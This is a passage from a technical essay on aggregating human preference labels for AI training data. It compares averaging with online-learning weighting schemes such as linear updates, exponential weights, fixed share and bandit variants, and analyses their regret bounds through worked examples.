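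These results favor averaging, but the person with the best past record is easier to beat than the best labeler in hindsight. Mannes and colleagues give the example of the economist Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate member of a panel of roughly 50 in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd, so someone who picked him for his record would have done badly.

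Mannes and colleagues also compared an average with individual forecasters in hindsight. They used short-term interest rate forecasts from 11 economists who had answered all 24 of the *Wall Street Journal*'s half-yearly surveys from January 1994 to July 2005. The panel's average forecast missed by a mean of 0.48 percentage points, which was better than all but three of the economists, so it had positive regret by this measure. With only 24 forecasts from each economist, it is hard to tell whether those three were more skilled or just lucky.

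The percentages are based on plain distances rather than squared ones, and on quantities that people can both overestimate and underestimate, so they don't carry over to probabilistic preference labels.

A later test, *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, used the median for numerical questions and the most popular answer for the rest, so it is also evidence about those rules. On a typical question, the crowd's answer was at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people did better. But the crowd was at least modestly better than average on every question, while even the best individuals sometimes did badly. This consistency means the crowd can do better than every individual in total, even if someone beats it on each question.

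Some forecasters do remain more accurate than others, though. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* analyzes 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. Weighting people by how much each had improved the group's forecasts gave better results than weighting them equally, and the gain came from finding experts who consistently outperformed the crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) also finds that small groups of elite forecasters have an advantage in both prediction markets and polls. These studies suggest that uniform averaging wastes information when a developer has a record of past results, but they compare groups with groups, so they don't show that any one expert would have beaten the best combination.

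### From the worst case to a typical pool

The linear-regret examples prove that a developer can't rely on averaging in every pool. They don't show how common the pools where it fails are, and the human evidence suggests that averaging often does well. But most of that evidence comes from factual questions and forecasts, and it may not apply to choices between AI responses.

The identity shows how much labelers must disagree for their average to beat the best of them. Suppose four labelers each lose 0.20 per prompt and a fifth loses 0.15. The mean loss is 0.19, which is 0.04 more than the best labeler's loss. The average therefore beats the best labeler if the spread exceeds 0.04, which means that reports typically lie more than 0.2 from their average. That seems achievable for people who form their opinions separately. If the fifth labeler instead loses 0.05 and the others 0.25, the spread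 has to exceed 0.16, so reports must typically lie more than 0.4 from their average. The maximum is 0.5, so the best labeler will probably beat the average.

Goldstein, McAfee and Suri similarly argue in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* that crowds are hard to beat where chance plays a large part, as in picking stocks, but that a smaller group could do better where some members clearly have more skill. By that reasoning, averaging should be safer for pairs that most labelers can judge about equally well than for specialist prompts.

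Small pools of labelers also limit what a developer can do about a weak majority. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Soll explains that choosing a select crowd is meant for cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people. Preference datasets often have only three to five labels per pair, which leaves few people to choose from.

A developer can calculate the spread from the reports alone, and it shows how much averaging gains over the mean labeler. To estimate the best labeler's advantage over the mean labeler, the developer also needs outcomes for at least a sample of the prompts, because the same reports are compatible with a large advantage or none at all.

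## Reweighting labelers by their past errors

Hao and Duan use the outcomes to adjust the labelers' weights, with the same rule in both papers. Everyone starts with a raw weight of 1, and after each slot the developer computes

new raw weight = old raw weight × (1 − α × average squared loss in the slot)

where α is the step size. A labeler who made no errors keeps his whole weight, and one who was certain and wrong on every prompt loses a fraction α of it. Raw weights never rise, but the label depends only on shares. A labeler's share grows whenever his loss in a slot is below the weighted average of the pool's losses.

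The results below assume that everyone reports what he believes. Whether the rule gives labelers a reason to do so is a separate question.

### The four prompts again

The table shows the rule applied to the three labelers from the earlier example, with one prompt per slot and a step size of 0.5. The weights shown are the ones the developer uses to form the label.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
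|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight of A | 1 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.931 |
| Raw weight of B | 1 | 0.920 | 0.846 | 0.779 |
| Raw weight of C | 1 | 0.680 | 0.677 | 0.555 |
| Weighted label | 0.567 | 0.755 | 0.415 | 0.592 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of the weighted label | 0.188 | 0.060 | 0.172 | 0.166 |
| Loss of the uniform average | 0.188 | 0.054 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

The total loss falls from 0.618 to 0.586, so the regret falls from 0.388 to 0.356. The gain is small, and reweighting hurts on prompt 2, because C gave the best report of the three there just after losing almost a third of his weight for a bad report on prompt 1.

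Four prompts are too few for the weights to change much. After the four prompts in the table, A holds 43% of the total weight. If the same four prompts and reports occurred ten times, he would hold about 90%.

### Why the regret can't grow quickly

The proof tracks the sum of the raw weights, which starts at N. It shows that this sum can't fall much below the best labeler's own weight, and that it must fall whenever the pool's weighted loss is high. Together these facts limit how much the scheme's loss can exceed the best labeler's.

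W is the sum of the raw weights after T slots, and L is the best labeler's total loss. M is the sum over all slots of the labelers' average loss, with each labeler's loss weighted by their share in that slot.

1. The best labeler's final weight is the product of his factors (1 − α × loss). Since no weight is negative, W is at least as large as this product. For x between 0 and 1/2, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x². A slot's loss is at most 1, so if α is at most 1/2, then ln W ≥ −αL − α²T.
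2. In each slot, the update multiplies the sum of the weights by exactly 1 − α × (weighted average loss). Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), it follows that ln W ≤ ln N − αM.
3. Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by α gives M − L ≤ (ln N)/α + αT.
4. The squared loss is convex, so the loss of a weighted average label is never more than the weighted average of the labelers' losses. The scheme's total loss is therefore at most M, and

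regret ≤ (ln N)/α + αT

The first term comes from starting without knowing which labelers are good, and it shrinks as the step size grows. The second comes from reacting too strongly to single slots, and it grows with the step size.

Hao and Duan take a longer route through step 2, using a general inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, and end up with 9αT/8 in place of αT. They then choose the step size that makes the total smallest:

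α = (2/3) √(2 ln N / T), which gives regret ≤ 3 √(T ln N / 2)

This is about 2.12 √(T ln N). The shorter proof gives 2 √(T ln N) with α = √(ln N / T). Freeman and colleagues had proved the same bound in 2020 for a similar rule that replaces each labeler's loss with the difference between that loss and the pool's weighted average.

Either way, the regret grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per slot approaches zero as T grows. The uniform average, the median and agreement weighting can't guarantee this. In the pool with one perfect labeler and four who are always certain and wrong, the uniform average has a regret of 64 over 100 slots. With Hao and Duan's step size, about 0.12 here, the reweighted label has a regret of about 6.7, nearly all of it from the early slots.

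The guarantee also improves when the best labeler is very accurate. A loss between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so αL can replace αT in the bound. If one labeler is perfect, the regret is at most (ln N)/α, however long the run lasts.

### What the bound is worth in practice

With 5 labelers and 100 slots, the regret bound is 26.9. A developer who ignored the labelers and answered 0.5 every time would lose only 25, so his regret couldn't be higher than that. At this length, the reweighting scheme therefore has a weaker guarantee than a rule that uses no information.

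The bound drops below 0.25 per slot only when T exceeds 72 ln N, which is about 116 slots for 5 labelers and 282 for 50. At the weekly cadence that Hao and Duan mention, 116 slots take more than two years. Guaranteeing regret of at most 0.05 per slot with 5 labelers would take about 2,900 slots, or more than 50 years.

The scheme can perform better than these figures suggest. Its regret of 6.7 in the last example is a quarter of the bound, even though the pool was terrible. But the theorem guarantees a developer very little within a realistic number of weeks.

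The step size also depends on T, so the developer has to know in advance how long he will run the procedure. If he doesn't, he can plan for a short run and restart with a plan twice as long each time one runs out. Freeman and colleagues note that this standard trick raises the regret only by a constant factor, which is at most about 3.4.

Small steps make the scheme slow to change its mind. In their second paper, Hao and Duan consider a newcomer who is more accurate than an established labeler but starts with less weight. They show that he catches up, in expected weight, within about

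ln(weight ratio) / (α × difference in loss per slot)

slots, and they describe this as quick adaptation. Suppose the established labeler has ten times the newcomer's weight and loses 0.05 more per slot. With the step size for 5 labelers and 100 slots, the formula gives 385 slots, nearly four times the length of the run. If the difference in loss is 0.2, it gives 96.

### More prompts or more slots

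A slot may contain many prompts, and making only one update from all of them seems wasteful. If the developer learned each outcome before labeling the next prompt, he could treat every prompt as its own slot. With 50 prompts in each of 100 slots, he would make 5,000 updates instead of 100. For 5 labelers, the guaranteed upper bound on regret per prompt would fall from 0.269 to 0.038.

In Hao and Duan's setting he can't do this, because he labels the whole batch and trains on it before he sees any outcome. He could still make 50 small updates in a row once the outcomes arrive, but no such change can improve the worst case. If the 50 prompts in a slot are near copies of one another, with the same reports and the same outcome, the batch contains no more information than a single prompt.

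Ordinary batches are more varied than that. An average over 50 different prompts is a much steadier measure of a labeler's accuracy than a single prompt, so a developer could reasonably take larger steps than the formula gives. The formula contains only N and T, so the step size is the same for a batch of 1,000 prompts as for a batch of one.

Shorter slots, by contrast, help even in the worst case. If traffic data arrived after a day and the developer updated daily, 116 slots would take less than four months. But he would also have to retrain the model, or at least relabel, every day.

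### A faster rate for the squared loss

So far the proof has used little more than the fact that the squared loss is convex and lies between 0 and 1. Another property of the squared loss allows a far better guarantee. Kivinen and Warmuth showed in 1999 that exponential weights, combined with averaging, keep the regret below 2 ln N for any number of slots.

After every slot, the new rule multiplies each labeler's raw weight by e^(−loss/2), which is the Hedge rule with a fixed rate of 1/2. The label is still the weighted average of the reports.

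For an outcome y of 0 or 1, consider e^(−(p − y)²/2) as a function of the report p. Its second derivative is ((p − y)² − 1) times the function itself, which is never positive when p lies between 0 and 1. The curve therefore bends downward everywhere, and its height at an average report is at least the average of its heights at the separate reports. If q is the weighted average label and s_i is labeler i's share, then

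e^(−(q − y)²/2) ≥ Σ_i s_i e^(−(p_i − y)²/2)

The right-hand side is exactly the factor by which the sum of the weights shrinks in that slot. Multiplying these inequalities over all slots gives

e^(−(scheme's total loss)/2) ≥ W / N ≥ e^(−L/2) / N

The second inequality holds because W is at least the best labeler's final weight. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 leaves

scheme's total loss ≤ L + 2 ln N

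The same argument works for slots with many prompts, because the corresponding function of all the labels in a batch is also concave.

For 5 labelers, 2 ln N is 3.2, or 0.032 per slot over 100 slots, compared with 0.269 from Hao and Duan's bound. This guarantee falls below 0.25 per slot after 13 weeks, while theirs takes 116. For 50 labelers, the limit on total regret is still only 7.8. Hao and Duan (2026) credit Hedge with regret of order √T under honest reporting, which greatly understates its performance with their own loss and way of combining reports.

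Vovk's aggregating algorithm improves the constant from 2 to 1/2, so the limit for 5 labelers is 0.8. It uses a rate of 2 and doesn't average the reports. Instead, the developer computes an allowance for each outcome y,

g(y) = −½ ln Σ_i s_i e^(−2(p_i − y)²)

and sets the label to ½(1 + g(0) − g(1)). This label never loses more than the allowance for the outcome that occurs. On prompt 1 of the table, the allowances are 0.312 for outcome 0 and 0.207 for outcome 1, so the label is 0.553 instead of the average, 0.567. Its loss would be 0.305 or 0.200, just inside the allowance in both cases.

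Fixing the step size at 1/2 in Hao and Duan's update doesn't give the same result, even though 1 − x/2 and e^(−x/2) are close for small x. Suppose one labeler always reports 1, another always reports 0.5, and every fifth outcome is 0 while the rest are 1. Over five slots, the bold labeler has a total loss of 1 and the cautious one has a total loss of 1.25, so the bold labeler is better. But the update multiplies the bold labeler's weight by 0.5 over those slots and the cautious one's by 0.875⁵, which is about 0.513. In the long run the cautious labeler gets nearly all the weight, and the regret grows by 0.05 per slot.

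Hao and Duan's update reduces a labeler's weight more when its loss comes in a few large amounts than when the same total loss builds up steadily. For any fixed step size, the update will therefore end up favoring the worse labeler in some pair, though with smaller steps the two labelers' total losses must be closer for this to happen. Exponential weights depend only on total loss, so they always end up favoring the better labeler.

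Hao and Duan accept the slower guarantee because exponential weights can reward a labeler for exaggerating. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a scheme that rewards honesty can achieve the faster rate.

### How much the winner owes to luck

Choosing the best labeler in hindsight favors lucky ones, so a scheme is measured against the luckiest labeler even when all N are equally skilled. How much harder this makes the benchmark to match depends on the loss.

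Under the absolute loss, the expected regret can be large. Suppose the labelers are the earlier ones who flip a coin to choose between 0 and 1, and the outcomes are fair coin flips too. Whatever label a scheme chooses, its expected absolute loss is 0.5 per prompt. With 100 labelers and 1,000 prompts, the scheme's expected total loss is 500, while the luckiest labeler gets about 54% right and loses about 460. The expected regret is therefore about 40 for every possible scheme.

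For large N and T, the luckiest labeler's lead is close to √(T ln N / 2). Every scheme has this much regret on average over the coin flips, so for each scheme there is a sequence on which its regret is at least this large. No scheme can therefore guarantee regret below this level under the absolute loss. Hao and Duan's bound for the squared loss is exactly three times as large.

Under the squared loss, a scheme that always answers 0.5 does better than even the luckiest of these coin flippers. The scheme loses only 250, while the luckiest flipper still loses about 460, because the squared and absolute losses are equal when every report is 0 or 1.

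The labelers could make luck count for more by being less extreme. Suppose each reports 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d at random. Compared with answering 0.5, a labeler gains d − d² when he leans the right way and loses d + d² when he leans the wrong way. Over T prompts he gains d for every correct lean beyond the number of wrong ones, but he pays d² on every prompt. The luckiest of N labelers has about √(2T ln N) more correct leans than wrong ones, so his lead is about

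d √(2T ln N) − d²T

This is largest when d is √(ln N / (2T)), which gives a lead of (ln N)/2 for any T. With 100 labelers and 1,000 prompts, d is about 0.05 and the lead is about 2.3. More prompts allow larger differences due to luck, but the labelers have to be closer to 0.5 to benefit from them, and the two effects cancel.

The absolute loss has no d² penalty, so the labelers can set d to 0.5 and gain the full √(T ln N / 2). Under the squared loss, Vovk's guarantee of (ln N)/2 matches what luck alone can produce for large N and T, so the guarantee leaves almost no room for improvement.

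For the same reason, Hao and Duan's proof loses the faster rate in its last step, which replaces the loss of the average label with the average of the labelers' losses. The difference between the two is the spread of the reports, which is what let an average beat everyone in the pool. Among the coin flippers, the spread is about 0.25 per prompt, far more than the luckiest labeler's lead. A proof that drops this spread can't give a bound below order √(T ln N).

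A developer who uses one labeler's report as the label also has a higher actual loss than the best labeler in hindsight. If every labeler flips a coin, following any one of them gives an expected squared loss of 0.5 per prompt. Over T prompts, the luckiest of the N labelers is again ahead by about √(T ln N / 2).

### Asking one labeler per slot

Asking the whole pool every time can take a lot of resources. Hao and Duan have a version with one report per slot, which they justify by the battery power, sensing and transmission that reports require of mobile workers. In that version, the developer learns nothing about the labelers he doesn't ask.

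The developer now has to explore. If a good labeler makes a bad mistake the first time he is asked, and the developer then avoids him, the developer will never find out that the mistake was a fluke. Every labeler therefore needs some chance of being asked in every slot, and each slot given to a poor labeler adds to the regret.

The developer records few losses for a labeler it rarely asks, so it has to correct for that. The usual method divides the observed loss by the probability of asking that labeler and records zero for everyone else. If a labeler has a 5% chance of being asked and has a loss of 0.2, the developer records a loss of 4. The recorded losses are right on average, since 5% of 4 is 0.2, but they vary widely. EXP3, the standard method of this kind, uses them in exponential weights and has regret of order √(TN ln N).

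Freeman and colleagues wanted a scheme that also rewards honesty, so they used the corrected losses in their own version of the linear update. With a small probability γ, their scheme asks somebody completely at random. They proved that

regret ≤ 2 (4T)^(2/3) (N ln N)^(1/3)

The power of 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of regret. Asking at random can add as much as γT, which favors a small γ. But the best labeler's guaranteed chance of being asked is only γ/N, so a single bad report can enter his record as a loss of N/γ. As the bold labeler showed, linear updates lower a labeler's weight more when his losses come in lumps, and the regret this adds rises as γ falls. If the best labeler never loses anything, his record has no lumps, and Freeman and colleagues note that their guarantee then improves to the rate of EXP3.

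For 5 labelers and 100 slots, their bound is about 218, more than twice the largest possible regret. It falls below 0.25 per slot only after about 66,000 slots. They suspected that their analysis was too pessimistic, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) later modified the algorithm by biasing its update and obtained nearly optimal regret, which for this kind of feedback is of order √(NT), up to logarithmic factors.

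Hao and Duan claim a similar rate for their own mechanism, with regret of at most 2√7 × √(NT ln N). Each labeler has a private score that starts at 1. When the developer asks him, the score shrinks according to his corrected loss, with a bias that offsets the cost of lumpy losses. His raw weight is then

(1 − β) × score + β

and the developer picks labelers with probabilities proportional to these weights. The parameter β is 2√(N ln N / (7T)), and it stops anyone's weight from falling to zero.

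The printed proof contains a significant error. Near the end, the right-hand side includes a term equal to the pool's average loss over the whole run. Hao and Duan replace this term with 2β times its value, on the grounds that β is at most 1/2. This makes the bound smaller, so the step would be valid only if β were at least 1/2. Without the replacement, the proof leaves a term that can grow in proportion to T.

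The mechanism has this problem too. The score of every labeler who makes any errors keeps shrinking, while β stays fixed. Eventually all the scores are tiny compared with β, so everyone's weight is close to β and the developer chooses almost uniformly again.

Suppose one of five labelers always gives the better response 0.61, for a loss of about 0.15, and the other four always report 0.5 and lose 0.25. In a run of a million slots, β is about 0.002. The best labeler's score falls below β after roughly 190,000 slots, and by 300,000 the developer asks all five about equally often. From then on the regret grows by 0.08 per slot, adding about 56,000 by the end of the run, compared with a claimed limit of about 15,000.

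Hao and Duan's simulation wouldn't reveal this, because its best worker has almost no loss, so his score barely shrinks. The problem seems simple to fix by turning the scores into shares before mixing in the uniform distribution, so that each labeler's chance is (1 − β) × share + β/N. The rest of their argument then appears to give order √(NT ln N), with a different constant, provided that labelers still report honestly under the changed rule.

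*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) studies labelers who care about being chosen in any future slot, not just the next one. Its mechanism sets aside randomly chosen slots for exploration and uses only those to form its estimates. Exploring in E slots adds up to E to the regret. The estimates are off by about √(N/E), which adds about T√(N/E) over the rest of the run. The sum is smallest when E is near T^(2/3) N^(1/3), and the regret has the same order, apart from a logarithmic factor.

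They believe, but haven't proved, that no mechanism that keeps such labelers honest can improve on T^(2/3). This doesn't contradict the better rate in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* because, as Komiyama and colleagues point out, that paper deals only with labelers who look one slot ahead.

They also mention that the developer could avoid this difficulty by obtaining one additional report per slot. He would take the label from the labeler he trusts most and ask a second labeler, chosen at random, only to learn about that second labeler. Exploration then no longer spoils any labels. The developer gets T exploratory reports instead of T^(2/3) N^(1/3), and the same rough calculation gives a regret of order √(NT).

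Even then, the pool size N matters much more than it does when everyone reports, where the bounds depend on N only through its logarithm. For a pool of 6,400 people, about the number who worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, Hao and Duan's bound for full reports falls below 0.25 per slot after 631 slots. With one report per slot, the limit they claim would take about 25 million slots to fall that low.

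## Weaker and harder targets than one fixed labeler

Instead of the best single labeler, a developer could compare a scheme with the average labeler's loss, the best fixed mix of labelers, the best labeler for each topic, the best sequence of labelers with a few switches, or the best labeler on every prompt. Targets with lower loss are harder to match.

Suppose half the prompts are about code and half about medicine, and the outcome is always 1. Labeler A reports 1.0 on code and 0.3 on medicine, and B does the reverse. Each has a loss of 0 on one subject and 0.49 on the other, which averages 0.245 per prompt. Weighting them equally gives a label of 0.65 on every prompt and a loss of 0.1225, and no other fixed weights do better.

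| Target | Loss per prompt |
|---|---|
| Average labeler | 0.245 |
| Best single labeler | 0.245 |
| Best fixed mix | 0.1225 |
| Best sequence with one switch | 0 to 0.245, depending on the order of the prompts |
| Best labeler per topic | 0 |
| Best labeler on each prompt | 0 |

The top two rows are equal only because A and B are equally accurate. A third labeler who always reported 0.3 would raise the average labeler's loss to 0.327 and leave the other rows unchanged.

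### Which targets imply which

If a scheme has vanishing regret against one target, it also has vanishing regret against every target with a higher loss. The best labeler never loses more than the average one. The best mix of labelers, the best choice per topic and the best sequence never lose more than the best labeler, because using that labeler throughout is an option in each case. A scheme that matches any of these three therefore also matches the best labeler.

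None of the three implies either of the others. In the example, choosing by topic beats the best mix. But if the two earlier labelers who alternated between 0.9 and 0.5 had seen prompts on only one topic, their average would lose 0.09 per prompt, while the best choice for that topic would lose 0.13. Switching helps only if the prompts come in the right order. If all the code comes before all the medicine, one switch brings the loss to zero. If code and medicine alternate every prompt for 1,000 prompts, nine switches reduce the loss only from 0.245 to 0.243.

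Choosing the best labeler separately for each prompt gives the lowest loss of all. A mixed label lies between the lowest and highest reports, and the outcome is 0 or 1, so some labeler's report is always at least as close to the outcome as the mixed label is.

No scheme can have vanishing regret against this last target. Suppose one labeler always reports 1, another always reports 0, and the outcomes are fair coin flips. One of them is right on every prompt, so the target has zero loss, but any label a scheme chooses has an expected loss of at least 0.25. At the other extreme, the uniform average of the labels never has a higher loss than the average labeler, and it can be computed without knowing any outcomes.

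The regret bounds below assume honest reports, and most are for exponential weights with a fixed learning rate of 1/2, which has regret of at most 2 ln N against the best labeler.

### The best fixed mix

A scheme that weights labelers by their individual accuracy can move away from the best mix. Suppose every slot is half code and half medicine, and B reports 0.29 instead of 0.3 on code. The best mix still has a loss of only 0.124. But A is now slightly more accurate than B, so exponential weights give A 97% of the weight after 1,000 slots, and the label's loss rises to 0.23. The scheme still meets its guarantee, which compares it only with the best single labeler.

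Exponentiated gradient, a method that Kivinen and Warmuth published in 1997, looks at how the combined label missed. After a prompt with label q and outcome y, the developer computes

new raw weight = old raw weight × e^(−2η(q − y) × report)

where η is the step size. If the outcome is 1 and the label fell short, the labelers with the highest reports gain the most share, and they gain more when the label missed by more.

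The regret bound follows from convexity. If s_i is labeler i's current share, u_i is his share in some fixed mix, and u is that mix's label, then

(q − y)² − (u − y)² ≤ Σ_i (s_i − u_i) × 2(q − y)p_i

The right-hand side is the regret in a problem where labeler i's loss is 2(q − y)p_i. These losses differ by at most 2 between labelers, so the standard analysis of Hedge gives

regret against the best mix ≤ √(2T ln N)

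with η = √(2 ln N / T). For 5 labelers and 100 slots, this is 17.9, compared with 3.2 for exponential weights against the best labeler. In a long run, the developer can do better by treating every possible mix as an expert, which gives regret of order N ln T.

Whether the harder target is worthwhile depends on how much the mix improves on the best labeler. With only A and B, the mix's advantage is 0.1225 per slot. Averaged over T slots, √(2T ln N) falls below that after 93 slots, and from then on the guarantee is stronger than a guarantee of matching the best labeler.

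Exponentiated gradient doesn't encourage honesty, however. If a labeler's report barely affects the label and he thinks the label is too low, he maximizes his expected raw weight by reporting 1.

Another benchmark is a fixed set of m labelers, as in Sadeghi and Fazel's *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023). In one version, a set's loss is the average of its members' losses. The best set then consists of the m most accurate labelers, and its loss can't be lower than that of the best labeler, so for m above 1 this is usually an easier target than Hao and Duan's.

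In their other version, a set's loss is the product of its members' losses, so it is zero whenever one member is exactly right. A and B together would have a loss of zero on every prompt, but a developer who needed one label and knew only that they were the best pair still wouldn't know whom to follow. This version suits a system that can act on several predictions at once, such as a cache that stores m files and succeeds if it contains the one a user requests.

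Sadeghi and Fazel show that treating each set of m labelers as one expert can keep labelers honest, with regret of order √(mT ln(N/m)) for N labelers over T rounds. But there are 2.1 million ways to choose 5 labelers from 50, so they also develop faster methods.

### Separate weights for each topic

A developer can keep separate weights for code and medicine to match the best labeler on each topic. In the example, with both topics in every slot, exponential weights kept this way would lose about 0.45 in total, no matter how long the run lasted. With a single set of weights, A and B would keep equal weight, and the label would lose 0.1225 in every slot.

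The regret bound depends on how the topics are spread over the slots. If every slot contains an equal share of each topic, every set of weights gets feedback in every slot, and the total regret is still at most 2 ln N. If each slot covers only one topic, each topic's weights get feedback only from that topic's slots, and the bound on total regret for K topics rises to 2K ln N. With 5 labelers, 10 topics and 100 slots, this bound is 32, or 0.32 per slot, which is more than the 0.25 per slot that a constant label of 0.5 would lose.

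Narrower topics therefore give the developer fewer past results to learn from on each topic. If every prompt were its own topic, he would have none, and the target would be the best labeler on each prompt, which is unattainable. He also has to define the topics before he sees the results, because if he picks the grouping that looks best afterwards, it may look best partly by luck.

### Labelers who answer only some prompts

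Labelers could do some of the sorting themselves. If A answered only the code prompts and B only the medical ones, every label in the example would be perfect from the start, and the developer wouldn't have to define any topics.

Hao and Duan leave for future work the case where labelers see only some prompts. Freund, Schapire, Singer and Warmuth studied this problem in 1997 for "specialists", their term for experts who may decline to make a prediction.

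1. The developer forms the label from the people who answered, using their current weights.
2. He fills in every missing report with that label.
3. He updates everyone's weight as usual.

On the prompts a labeler skipped, he now has the same loss as the scheme, so those prompts cancel out of the comparison. For each labeler, the scheme is therefore guaranteed to lose at most 2 ln N more than he does on the prompts he answered.

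This also avoids having to decide who is best when people have answered different questions. Someone who judged ten easy prompts may have a lower average loss than a better labeler who judged hundreds of hard ones. The guarantee compares each labeler with the scheme on the prompts that labeler judged.

But the guarantee is weak for a labeler who answers rarely. For a pool of 6,400 people, 2 ln N is 17.5, so if each prompt is its own slot, a labeler has to answer more than 70 prompts before the limit on the scheme's excess loss falls below 0.25 per prompt. Many people in a large crowd may never answer that many.

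### Following a change in who is best

Now suppose the first 250 slots contain only code and the next 250 only medicine. With Hao and Duan's step size for two labelers, A has 98.7% of the weight when the subject changes. B's weight then grows, but it doesn't equal A's until after the final slot. The scheme loses about 95 in total, while the best single labeler loses 122.5, so the scheme's regret is about −27. Yet in the second half the scheme loses about 0.36 per slot, while B makes no errors.

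Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a small change to the standard algorithm. In the simplest form, called fixed share, the developer updates the weights as usual and then moves a small fraction of each labeler's weight to the others. This keeps every labeler's weight from falling close to zero, so a labeler who becomes accurate can regain weight quickly.

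If the developer uses exponential weights and moves 1/499 of the weight after each slot, B's share never falls below about 0.9%. B has more than half the weight 17 slots after the change, and the total loss is about 7. With the same learning rate but without moving any weight, the total loss would be about 121, almost as much as the best single labeler's.

The cost follows from treating each possible sequence of labelers as an expert. With two labelers and 500 slots, there are 998 sequences with one switch, so exponential weights over the sequences have a regret of at most 2 ln 998 = 13.8. Fixed share has a slightly higher limit, 15.8, but needs only one weight per labeler. For N labelers and k switches, the count gives

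2 ln [N × (N − 1)^k × (number of ways to place k switches)]

With 5 labelers, 500 slots and 3 switches, this is 45, or 0.09 per slot. Herbster and Warmuth also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the run. If the best sequence has a total loss of L, the extra loss is of order k ln N + k ln(L/k), a much better bound when that sequence is very accurate.

With 5 labelers and 500 slots, allowing one switch instead of none raises the limit by about 15. If the new labeler loses 0.1 less per slot than the old one, the switch has to help for about 152 slots to make up for the higher limit. Switching doesn't help when every slot is half code and half medicine, because A and B then lose the same amount in each slot.

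Developers can also combine switching with mixing. *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001) extends the guarantees to a sequence of different linear combinations. After each update, its method moves the weights back into a chosen region if they have left it.

### When new labelers join

A newcomer can pose a similar problem, because the established labelers may already hold most of the weight. With 5 labelers and 500 slots, Hao and Duan's step size is about 0.053. By their catch-up formula, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of an established labeler's weight and loses 0.1 less per slot than that labeler may need up to 431 slots to catch up. One who arrives after the first 70 slots might not catch up before the run ends.

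The result also applies only to expected raw weights, and its proof assumes outcomes are independent from slot to slot. In an actual run, catching up could take longer.

Hao and Duan emphasize that the limit doesn't depend on how long the established labeler has been in the pool. This is true for a given weight ratio, but the ratio usually grows with time if he has been more accurate than the others. In the run where medicine followed code, A built up a lead of about 77 to 1 over 250 slots, and B needed another 250 to overcome it.

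The developer also has to choose the newcomer's starting weight. The catch-up result assumes that this weight is below the established labeler's. If the newcomer starts at 1, as everyone did in the first slot, he may begin far ahead. With the same step size, an established labeler who loses 0.1 per slot has a raw weight of 0.26 after 250 slots, so the newcomer would have almost four times as much influence. Labelers with poor records could also benefit from leaving and rejoining under another name.

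With exponential weights, if a newcomer enters with share s, the scheme's loss from then on is at most his own loss plus 2 ln(1/s). His entry raises the limit on regret against everyone else by 2 ln(1/(1 − s)). These amounts are 4.6 and 0.21 for a starting share of 10%, and 9.2 and 0.02 for a share of 1%.

A single newcomer with a 10% starting share adds little to the limit for the existing labelers, but one in every slot would add 0.21 per slot, so a pool with many arrivals needs smaller starting shares. Newcomers would still catch up sooner than under Hao and Duan's rule, taking about 46 slots with the same ten-to-one disadvantage and difference in loss.

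### The best committee

Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, object to the best single expert as a target because a group vote can be more accurate. If three independent experts are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 82.6% of the time. Liu and Etesami mainly have language models in mind as the experts, but their theory would apply equally to people.

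They use two targets. One is the committee whose majority vote is most likely to be correct when each member has one vote. The other is the best weighted vote, which is always at least as accurate. Regret is the target's expected accuracy minus the scheme's, added up over the rounds. They assume each expert has a fixed probability of being right, whereas Hao and Duan's bound also covers labelers whose accuracy changes without warning.

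To find the best committee, Liu and Etesami start with every expert and estimate each one's accuracy, along with a margin of error. They prove that, for independent experts, the best committee always consists of the most accurate ones, so their scheme only has to determine how many to keep. Once the margins show that one expert is clearly worse than another, the scheme tests whether removing the worse expert and everyone ranked below would make the vote less accurate, and removes them all if it wouldn't.

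The regret is of order N ln T / gap², where the gap is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two experts. This expression grows slowly with T, but it can be very large when the gap is small. With 20 experts, a gap of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, it is about 1.8 million, though the regret can't exceed 10,000. The proof also requires accuracy estimates precise enough to decide who belongs on the committee, which can make the effective gap even smaller.

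For the weighted vote, the scheme adds a margin to each expert's estimated accuracy and computes the weights that would be best if the experts were that accurate. Liu and Etesami claim regret of order √(NT ln T) under an assumption that limits how much the vote's accuracy can change when the experts' accuracies change. For cases where the assumption fails, they give a bound with an extra factor of about 2^N. The assumption always holds for independent experts. If one expert's accuracy rises by 0.01, the vote's accuracy can rise by at most 0.01, because that expert's answer affects the result only when it decides the vote.

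The proof does appear to have a different problem. It uses the error in the sum of N accuracy estimates, where independent errors partly cancel. But the scheme adds a separate margin for each expert, and these don't cancel. Summing those margins gives a bound of order N√(T ln T).

Liu and Etesami also say their guarantees remain valid for correlated experts, but the choice of committee assumes that experts err independently. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time and make the same mistakes, while two others are right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes. Under the formula for independent experts, a committee of all five is best, with a predicted accuracy of 92.6%. But the three who err together always form a majority, so the actual accuracy is 80%. A committee of one of those three and the other two experts would reach 86%. Labelers who share a taste for long answers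 could cause the same problem.

Voting also ignores how confident labelers are. In the code and medicine example, A votes correctly on code and B on medicine, so each is right half the time. Because they disagree on every prompt, no fixed weights can make their vote right more than half the time. But the average of their reports is always 0.65, which favors the better response. The best committee is therefore a poor target for probabilistic labels, though it can be harder to match than the best expert when labelers report only which response they prefer.

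### Choosing a target

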